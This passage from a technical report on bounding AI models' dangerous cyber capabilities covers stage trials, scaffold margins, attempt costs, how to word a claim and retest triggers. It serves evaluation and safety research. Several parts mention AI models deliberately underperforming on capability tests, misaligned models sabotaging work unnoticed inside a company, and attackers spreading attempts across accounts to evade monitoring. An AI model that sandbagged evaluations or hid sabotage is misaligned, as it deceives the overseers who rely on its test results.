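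These figures assume that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first try, so they are too high if the agent keeps making the same mistake. To get an upper bound, the evaluator should find the highest success rate in the repeated stage trials and use its upper confidence limit for every try.

### Which figure to report

For an inability argument, the main figure should be the upper confidence limit on the probability of at least one success within the number of attempts the threat allows. The calculation should assume that hand-offs are ideal and that the agent keeps its progress unless the target would erase it. The 15.1% for a single attempt would be the right main figure only if an attacker had just one chance at each stage.

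The developer has to justify the number of attempts separately. At $10 each, 20 complete attempts cost $200, so few attackers would stop there for lack of money. A better reason for assuming a low limit might be that the target detects intruders and shuts them out after one or two failures. If the developer claims that nobody will succeed, the count has to include every attacker's attempts.

By this standard, the five-stage model's results can't support an inability argument. Its ceiling is 92% for ten stage attempts even before allowing for chance, and its full-run rates already give 40%. The argument could work for a model whose upper limit is 10% at every stage. With 20 stage attempts and saved progress, that model would finish at most 4.3% of the time. Establishing a separate 10% limit for each of the five stages, with 95% confidence overall, would take 44 attempts per stage, all failures.

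A report should give the full-run and halfway figures alongside the upper bound because they show how much of the bound depends on better context management. Peng and colleagues also ask for the raw counts, which let readers recalculate the limits under other assumptions.

Developers can also calculate the expected cost of a success, which Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes because the success rate alone is incomplete. If attempts are independent and each is run to completion, this is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At $10 per attempt, the five-stage attack would cost about $530 per success at the full-run rate, $157 at the halfway rate and $66 with ideal hand-offs. A low success rate offers little protection if an attacker can buy enough attempts for a few hundred dollars.

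## Choosing a margin for methods not yet invented

An upper bound based on ideal hand-offs allows for better context management, bad luck in the trials and repeated attempts, but not for new methods that make the model better at the stage itself. Someone might write a better tool for reading network traffic, find a prompt that stops the model from giving up early, or have the model propose several commands and run only the best one. To cover such methods, the evaluator adds a margin to the measured success rates.

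### Gains that the bound already includes

Published scaffold improvements usually combine several kinds of gain, and the bound already allows for some of them. Adding the full published improvement to the ideal hand-off rates would count those gains twice.

| Source of a later gain | What allows for it |
|---|---|
| Better summaries, notes and memory | Ideal hand-offs |
| More attempts, or cheaper ones | The number of attempts in the calculation |
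| More tokens per attempt | The budget of the stage trials, if it is generous |
| Better tools, prompts and choice of actions | The margin |
| Fine-tuning by someone who has the weights | A separate test of fine-tuned versions |

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows how large the double counting could be. One version of a coding scaffold sent the model its full history and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself. On 169 software fixes, the second version raised the share that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved by 17.2 percentage points with a 20,480-token window and by 6.5 points with a 43,008-token window. With a 262,144-token window, which almost no run filled, the share was 0.6 points lower with the second version.

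Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from relieving a full window. A stage trial starts with a short note in a mostly empty window, so an evaluator who added 17 points to its success rate would be allowing for a problem the trial didn't have. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with four other models. Context management helped mainly by preventing runs from overflowing the context window, and it helped less as the window grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

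Some published gains would not carry over to new tasks at all. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied automated searches in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites a scaffold and keeps the version that scores best on practice tasks. They compared each winner with the original scaffold, given the same amount of computing, and with a copy of the winner that had any benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. At most about a third of the gain came from improvements that might work elsewhere. In five of the 21 cases, the new scaffold did worse than the original on tasks not used in the search.

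The most extreme scaffolds solved every practice task in a household game without calling the model, because the agent that wrote them had hard-coded the solution. An attacker could similarly tailor a scaffold to one company's network. A successful attack would then reflect the ability of the scaffold's author, with little or no contribution from the tested model.

### METR's guidelines and its GPT-4 experiment

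The guidelines METR (formerly ARC Evals) published in 2024 are an early attempt to account for later improvements when testing a model. They are meant to produce a score that reflects what a moderate amount of further work could get out of the model, without the evaluator having to do all of that work first.

Besides the "spurious" and "real" failures described earlier, the guidelines have a "tradeoffs" category for failures with an easy fix that could cause trouble on other tasks. Poor summaries belong here, because a short one may omit something important and a long one may use up the context window. The evaluator can either repair such a failure during the final test and let the run continue, or improve the scaffold on practice tasks and count whatever failures remain. The first option is safer for an upper bound, and an ideal hand-off amounts to making that repair at every stage.

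At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they consider their safety margin sufficient. METR recommends checking these declarations later by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the projection with what agents went on to achieve.

METR also ran an experiment to find out how large the margin should be, using 195 tasks that included programming, server repair and research questions, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The raw model, not yet trained to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks, and the version from June 2023 completed 30%. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold made a similar difference.

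METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. It changed the message format, added tools for browsing and editing files, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second copy of the model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently.

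The larger gain came from changing the weights, so it is weak evidence of how much a later scaffold could add to a fixed model. The 8-point gain is more relevant, but METR lists reasons why its estimates could be wrong in either direction. METR chose tasks of suitable difficulty for its agents, which tends to exaggerate differences. On the other hand, it left out several obvious techniques and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service. Only two of the 195 tasks were classed as cybersecurity.

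### Comparisons between complete scaffolds

Later comparisons have mostly found small differences between well-built scaffolds. In February 2026, METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI optimise for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time the task takes a human. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

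Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. The comparison may still understate what the commercial scaffolds can do, because their designers expect a person to check in on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering to do more, even though there was no user to reply. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for that scaffold, though it had found little benefit from Codex in its earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

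Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, provide the strongest evidence that differences between scaffolds are small, because they also measured how much results vary between identical runs. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and no context management. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

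There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, probably because it ended the run when a response hit the length limit, whereas Claude Code asked the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who uses one scaffold for every model could underestimate some models by about 8 to 14 points.

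*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds with two models on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. An attacker paying by the token could therefore make about 40 times as many attempts on the same budget with the cheaper scaffold. If each attempt succeeds independently 2% of the time, 40 attempts give a 55% chance of at least one success. The evaluator should count this saving as extra attempts, since the success rate per attempt barely changes.

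*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on ordinary scaffold development. The team ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 software tasks, using the same model throughout. Later releases showed no statistically significant gain in tasks solved and used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a gain of a few percentage points, but a large improvement would probably have shown up.

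Starace (2026) found much larger gaps in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a simple loop, one that separates planning, acting and checking, and one that writes a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with the simple loop and 84% with the scaffold that separates planning, acting and checking.

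That 28-point gap is hard to interpret. It excludes runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's service, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had different tools: it had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two other scaffolds had the same tools as each other and helped Opus about equally, so the tools may account for much of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, which may have made written plans more useful than usual.

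Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At the harder level, the gaps were 26 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Opus 4.7, so there was no such trend among the Claude models. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points. An evaluator can't assume that a more capable new model needs a smaller margin.

Deliberate optimisation can still raise scores. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes an automated search that raised success from 53% to 62% on GAIA2, a newer set of assistant tasks, and from 40% to 50% on Terminal-Bench 2. But the benefit may be limited to similar tasks. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), four rounds of automated changes to Claude Code raised scores by 0.12 on the three research tasks used in the search and by 0.06 on related ones, with no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

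### Why the gains differ

Task length matters most when the history no longer fits in the context window, as in Lewis's experiment. Most of the studies that found small differences between scaffolds used tasks that fit easily, so they can't show that scaffolds matter little in a 20-hour network attack. They are more useful for setting a margin on a single stage, because a stage trial is also fairly short and starts with plenty of free space in the window.

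Some of the largest gaps come from weak baselines. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A future scaffold won't add 54 points to a setup that already works. METR's two comparisons also fit this explanation, since there was much less to gain over the trained versions of GPT-4 than over the raw model, and METR's 2026 scaffolds already worked well.

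A test's budget can hide a gain or create one. Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes, so their results would miss any advantage of a scaffold that needed longer. In Lewis's tightest test, the better version took about twice as many steps, because the other kept running out of room. Before choosing a margin, an evaluator should therefore run the stage trials with enough tokens for success to level off. Otherwise the margin must also cover any gain from extra tokens that a later user could buy.

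### The dispute over unused capability

Researchers disagree about how much capability today's scaffolds leave unused. Some argue that a better scaffold adds little compared with waiting six months for a better-trained model. Developers now train models directly on agent tasks, which brings out abilities that once required clever prompting. METR's experiment supports this view, since METR's scaffold work added far less than OpenAI's training did.

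Others argue that evaluators systematically underestimate models because companies that sell coding agents put much more work into their scaffolds than evaluators do. They also expect people to keep finding new uses for old models, as happened with GPT-3. On this view, nobody being able to name the missing technique today is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

For coding, the first group has the better evidence. Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's scaffolds, and a scaffold with only a command line kept up with commercial products in most of Liu and Han's comparisons. But developers train their models heavily on coding, so larger gains may remain in work that gets less attention. Network attacks could be an example. Irregular's success rates on them roughly doubled within a month, and the new model apparently wasn't the main reason.

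The comparison with waiting for a better model is also of only limited help in setting a bound. The bound has to cover anything people might still do with the current model, and the next model will get its own evaluation. Even a gain much smaller than the one from retraining could push a model that is already close to a danger threshold over it.

### Points, odds, training compute and months

An evaluator can express a margin in several units, and the same gain can look small in one and very large in another. Percentage points are the simplest. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a rate of 50% has odds of 1 and a rate of 80% has odds of 4. Multiplying the odds by a factor $k$ turns a success rate $p$ into

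$$p' = \frac{kp}{1-p+kp}.$$

Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced a third unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It measures how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the new method. They estimated that most of the tools, prompts, scaffolds and other additions to existing models they reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

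One of their examples shows how the conversion works. On a maths benchmark, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 72% instead of 52%, a gain of 20 points. A better way of checking solutions added 8 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, that improvement is worth

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

times the training compute. Starting from 52%, the same 8 points multiply the odds by only about 1.4. If a developer's training compute quadrupled every year, an eightfold increase would take 18 months. An evaluator could thus describe the same modest gain as "8 points" or "a year and a half of progress". (The real delay would be shorter, because training methods improve as well.)

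All of these units become unreliable when the measured rate is close to zero. The table shows what happens with points and odds.

| Measured rate | After adding 10 points | After doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 11% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 100% | 95% |

Adding 10 points treats a model that has never passed a stage as if it passed one time in ten, whatever the reason for its failures. Doubling the odds has the opposite problem, because it leaves a pass rate of zero at zero. It can also miss the sudden jump when a model gains an essential tool it lacked. For example, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 0.1 to 43.9 once it could run code on the text, and no plausible odds factor would have covered that change.

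The compute-equivalent gain can become meaningless when scores are near zero, because larger models may fail the task too. If 200 times the compute adds almost nothing to the score, even a tiny gain from a new method converts into an enormous factor. The calculation gave a factor of 1.2 million for one combination of methods in mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high. They also warn against using the measure to compare an agent with a model that has no way to act. The factors for separate methods probably can't be multiplied, since each new method is likely to add less than the one before.

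Measuring the margin in months of progress is unreliable for a similar reason. On one set of hard cyber challenges, leading models went from near zero to roughly 60% in about half a year, so a six-month margin could represent almost any gain in capability. Much of that progress came from new training, which can't improve a model whose weights are fixed. Eli and Joel tried to forecast the growth of compute-equivalent gains for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI and concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommended measuring performance on dangerous tasks directly and testing how well different enhancements combine.

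### Adding the margin to each stage

Odds are the most practical unit for stage trials because multiplying them by a factor can never produce a success rate above 100%. The evaluator needs to apply the factor to the upper confidence limit, not the measured rate, because the limit is above zero even if every trial failed. The table converts some of the gains above into odds factors.

| Comparison | Success rates | Odds factor |
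|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4, simple and best scaffold | 30% and 38% | 1.4 |
| *AutoSaddler*, Terminal-Bench 2 | 40% and 50% | 1.5 |
| Liu and Han, Qwen3.8-27B | 70% and 79% | 1.6 |
| Liu and Han, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hardest tasks | 46% and 60% | 1.8 |
| Starace, Claude Opus 4.7, harder questions | 56% and 84% | 4.1 |

A factor of two would have covered every row except the last, where the two scaffolds had different tools. An evaluator who has already tried good tools and several prompts in the stage trials could reasonably use two as the main figure. A factor of four is a sensible stress test, and a better main figure if the evaluator had little time to work on tools or the task is unlike anything the developer trains on. Both factors are judgements based on a few existing scaffolds, so a 95% confidence limit on the trials doesn't make the margin 95% certain.

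Even doubling the odds of success at each stage has a large effect on the chance of finishing them all. In the earlier example, a model with an upper limit of 10% at each of five stages had at most a 4.3% chance of finishing in 20 stage attempts with saved progress. Doubling the odds raises the limit to 18% for each stage and 29% for finishing. Quadrupling them raises those limits to 31% and 78%.

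Doubling the odds of the final 4.3% instead would give only 8%, which would be too low because a better tool or prompt could help at every stage, and the gains multiply. The factors in the table come from short tasks that resemble a single stage. A gain measured on a complete long task already includes this multiplication, so an evaluator should not apply that gain to each stage.

The evaluator needs stronger evidence from the trials to keep the final figure at 4.3% after adding a margin. Without a margin, the evaluator needed 44 failures and no successes at each of the five stages to show a 10% limit. A margin of a factor of two lowers the limit the trials must show at each stage to 5.3%, which takes 86 failures per stage. A factor of four lowers it to 2.7%, which takes 169. At $10 per trial, the total cost rises from $2,200 to $4,300 with a factor of two, or $8,450 with a factor of four.

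More failed trials support a smaller margin only if the model had the right tools. When a model fails a stage every time, the evaluator should read the transcripts to find out what stopped it before running another hundred trials. If the model was trying to read a binary file without a suitable program, for example, the evaluator should supply one and restart the trials. A model that still fails with good tools, clear advice and plenty of tokens is much better evidence for a small margin than one that has failed many times in the same poor setup.

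## Stating the claim and deciding when to test again

An upper bound holds only under the conditions the evaluator tested or assumed. The people deciding on a release may read only a sentence or two of the evaluator's report, so those sentences have to include the conditions. They also have to give the bound an expiry date, because scaffolds keep improving after the test.

### A weak and a sound wording

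Suppose a model fails all 86 trials at each stage of a five-stage network attack. After doubling the odds at each stage as a margin, the evaluator can claim a limit of 10% per stage, and 4.3% for the whole attack within 20 stage attempts. A weak report of this finding would be:

> Even with state-of-the-art elicitation, the model was unable to carry out a multi-stage network attack.

A sound one would be:

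> The checkpoint of 3 November 2026, available only through the developer's service and without fine-tuning, has at most a 4.3% chance of completing this five-stage attack within 20 stage attempts. The target is a small office network with no active defender, and the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Each attempt can use up to 50 million tokens. The model failed all 86 trials at each stage, starting from states prepared by experts and using the best of several hand-off notes. It also failed full runs with tuned compaction, memory files and subagents. The 4.3% figure is based on a 10% limit on the chance of success at each stage. That limit allows for chance in the trials at 95% confidence, then doubles the odds of success to allow for later tools and prompts. The claim assumes that no later scaffold will exceed the limit at any stage, that no route skips a stage, and that the model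 did not fail on purpose. It expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if one of the listed triggers occurs.

The long version of the claim is harder to quote, but a reader can see what would make it false. The 95% figure accounts only for random variation in the trials, not for errors in the margin or the assumptions.

The exact checkpoint matters because one product name can cover several checkpoints. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim about "Mythos Preview" based on the older checkpoint would have seemed to cover the newer one too.

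The same post contains a good short example of a conditional result. AISI estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes, meaning it expects the model to complete four out of five cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate covers only tasks like those in AISI's test suite, run in AISI's set-up with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI accepts that the cap and the simple scaffold understate what models can do. They keep results comparable over time, and without the cap, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that scores would probably still rise beyond that. The 16-minute figure is therefore useful for tracking progress, but a developer could not cite it as an upper bound.

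The assumption about deliberate failure also needs to be explicit. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models could lower their performance on dangerous-capability tests, either on instruction or by their own choice.

### How access changes the claim

The limit of 20 attempts is reasonable only if something stops the attacker after 20. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing the current stage and progress is saved, the chance of finishing grows quickly with more attempts.

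| Stage attempts | Chance of completing all five stages |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 98% |

At $10 per attempt, 100 attempts cost $1,000. A serious attacker could spend far more. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines one kind of outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The code applies this definition to protecting model weights, but the same budget would buy on the order of 100,000 attempts.

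Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep trying, use any scaffold that appears later, and fine-tune the model or train add-ons for it. To keep the 4.3% figure for 100 attempts, the evaluator would need about 475 failures at each stage instead of 86, and 100 attempts is still low for an open model. In practice, the claim has to rest on at least one stage that the model almost certainly can't pass. An expiry date also does little for an open model, because the developer can't recall the weights. The evaluator should choose a margin that covers the years people will use the model.

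Anyone who steals the weights can do all the same things. A claim about a model that the developer serves from its own computers therefore depends on nobody stealing the weights, and should cite the evidence for that.

A provider that serves the model can see how many tokens people use, watch for attacks, close accounts and withdraw the model. This can justify a limit on attempts, but only if the monitoring works. An attacker may spread the stages of an attack over many accounts so that no single account shows all of them. The evaluator should have a test team try this and count how many attempts it makes before the provider stops it.

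The developer's own staff may have unreleased scaffolds and much larger token budgets than customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages of access, from research to employee use to external release, with a safety review before each move. An inability claim also needs to be reviewed for each stage, because a bound that holds for customers may not hold for an agent working inside the company.

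### Events that should trigger a new test

The evaluator should list the triggers before the release and name the person who watches for them.

| Event | First check |
|---|---|
| The provider adds a compaction or memory feature | Repeat some stage trials with the feature on |
| A public scaffold beats the tested one on the development tasks | Run that scaffold in the stage trials |
| Users run the model with more tokens than the test allowed | Repeat the trials at the larger budget |
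| A stronger model becomes available to write summaries or coordinate subagents | Have it write new hand-off notes from the archived records |
| Someone publishes a tool or exploit that makes a stage easier | Repeat that stage with the tool |
| The developer trains the model further, allows fine-tuning or releases the weights | Run the full evaluation again |
| A user completes a stage that the model never passed in testing | Suspend the claim and investigate |

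A stronger model can improve the ideal hand-off note, because the rules allow the note to include any conclusion that a current model can draw from the record. This is easy to overlook because the tested model has not changed.

A new compaction feature doesn't automatically cancel the claim, because the test used ideal hand-offs to allow for one. The evaluator still has to check whether the feature raises any stage's success rate above its limit. In the example, 44 failures in 44 trials at each stage would show directly that the model's success rate is still below 10% with the new feature. Those trials would cost $2,200, about half as much as the original ones. If a stage's success rate had risen to 10%, 44 trials would produce at least one success 99% of the time, and any success should lead to a full new test.

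Passing this check keeps the claim valid until its expiry date but leaves no margin for the next improvement. To renew the claim, the evaluator needs 86 failures per stage again, with the new feature on.

For public scaffolds, the evaluator needs a threshold, or every small gain will trigger a test. One option is a 1.4-fold increase in the odds of success on short development tasks, which uses up about half of a twofold margin. This would raise a 50% success rate to 58%. Detecting a gain this small takes around 300 runs with each scaffold, so results from a public leaderboard with 50 tasks can suggest that a check is due but can't confirm that the threshold has been reached.

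Six months is a common interval for reviews, but little evidence supports it as an expiry period. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records in its change log that the company moved from three months to six in 2024 because frequent evaluations were crowding out more thorough ones. That reason is sensible but unrelated to how fast scaffolds improve. A claim that depends heavily on the margin should expire sooner.

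### What to archive

The expensive part of the original test is the experts' work on states and notes, and an archive makes it reusable. For each stage, the evaluator should keep:

- the saved environment, including the versions of all software in it
- the full history that led to it, if an agent produced the state
- every hand-off note, with its author and the record it came from
- the scaffold's code, prompts, tools and settings
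- the grading script, every transcript and the raw counts

The developer also has to keep the tested checkpoint runnable, since a newer one can't replace it. The developer should also archive the development tasks and the tested scaffold's scores on them, because without these nobody can tell later whether a public scaffold is better than the tested one. The archive will contain working attack methods, so it needs strict access controls.

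The EU code requires less than this. Developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. They must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. From five transcripts out of 430 trials, a reviewer could see what a typical failure looks like but could not recalculate the bound. A written description would not let an evaluator restart a stage with a new scaffold.

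### What current rules and frameworks require

The EU code has the most specific requirements. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's policy are the companies' own rules.

| | Elicitation and scaffolds | Allowance for later gains | When to look again |
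|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", matching likely attackers and expected use | A "safety margin" of unstated size | After material changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| OpenAI | "the best presently-available scaffolds" | Treats a single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" | As techniques change, or after a significant change in deployment |
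| Anthropic | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | A risk report every three to six months |

The EU code, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's section on measuring capabilities don't mention context management, though the EU code and OpenAI's framework cover it indirectly, through scaffolds. Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a regulator could reasonably object if a developer argued that one default compaction setting is enough. They also consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which would have helped Irregular when it lacked time to explore compaction.

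The code comes closest to requiring a conditional claim. The safety margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for the possibility that the tests did not bring out everything the model could do. Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their justification, which are in effect a list of triggers. The code's own examples of reasons to update a report include new tools and more computing power at the time of use.

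OpenAI is right to treat a single result as a lower bound, but its decision process makes limited use of the idea. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI says it accounts for the uncertainty but gives no method for doing so. The framework dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version is on the way.

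The first version of Anthropic's policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and required a sixfold buffer. In 2024 the company replaced these figures with more general requirements to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how later research would affect the results. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. The current version has neither the figures nor the general requirements. It calls for an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, but not when a better scaffold appears for an existing one, so such a scaffold might go unexamined until the next regular report.

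Published test reports may also contain these details. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reporting of eight developers, including Google DeepMind, with the EU code's elicitation requirement. It checks whether they report information such as flexible token limits and success over several attempts, which a reader needs to turn a score into a conditional claim.

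### Where developers still argue from inability

OpenAI can no longer justify releasing its strongest models by arguing that they lack the ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, classes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for this risk. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, so OpenAI has to base its case for release on safeguards.

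For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's policy also depends on safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. For automated AI research, the argument that a model lacks the capability is getting weaker. The blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra concluded from a METR investigation that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

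Limited capability still matters a lot in arguments about misaligned models, which might pursue harmful goals of their own. Anthropic's policy allows an early safety case on sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations". In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

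Better context management could weaken that judgement. An agent might need to keep track of a plan over a long period to carry out sabotage unnoticed, and better memory would make this easier. The sabotage would also take place inside the company, where new scaffolds arrive first. METR reviewed the risk as a whole and did not calculate a bound of the kind described here, so its review can't tell us how much the conclusion would change with better scaffolds.

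Inability arguments also remain common for less capable models, and some rely on earlier findings about another model. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The EU code lets a developer treat a model as safe if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than an accepted reference model on light-weight benchmarks. Short benchmarks could miss a difference that appears only in long runs. For example, if the new model is better at continuing from its own summaries, it could match the reference model on every short test and still get much further in a network attack.

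### A reviewer's checklist

| Question | Reason to send the claim back |
|---|---|
| Which checkpoint does the claim cover, and who can use it? | It gives only a product name |
| What stops an attacker after the stated number of attempts? | The weights are public, or nobody has tested the monitoring |
| Were scores still rising at the token limit? | The report has results for only one budget |
| Did the full runs actually trigger compaction? | The report has no count of compactions |
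| Which hand-off gave the highest success rate at each stage? | The evaluator tried only one kind of note |
| How many independent saved states did the trials use? | Hundreds of trials came from a handful of states |
| Where did the evaluator apply the margin? | It went on the final figure instead of on each stage |
| What does the confidence level cover? | The report presents it as the probability that the model is safe |
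| Could the model have failed on purpose? | Nobody read the transcripts or looked for signs of it |
| Who watches the triggers, and what can they do? | No named person has the power to restrict the model |
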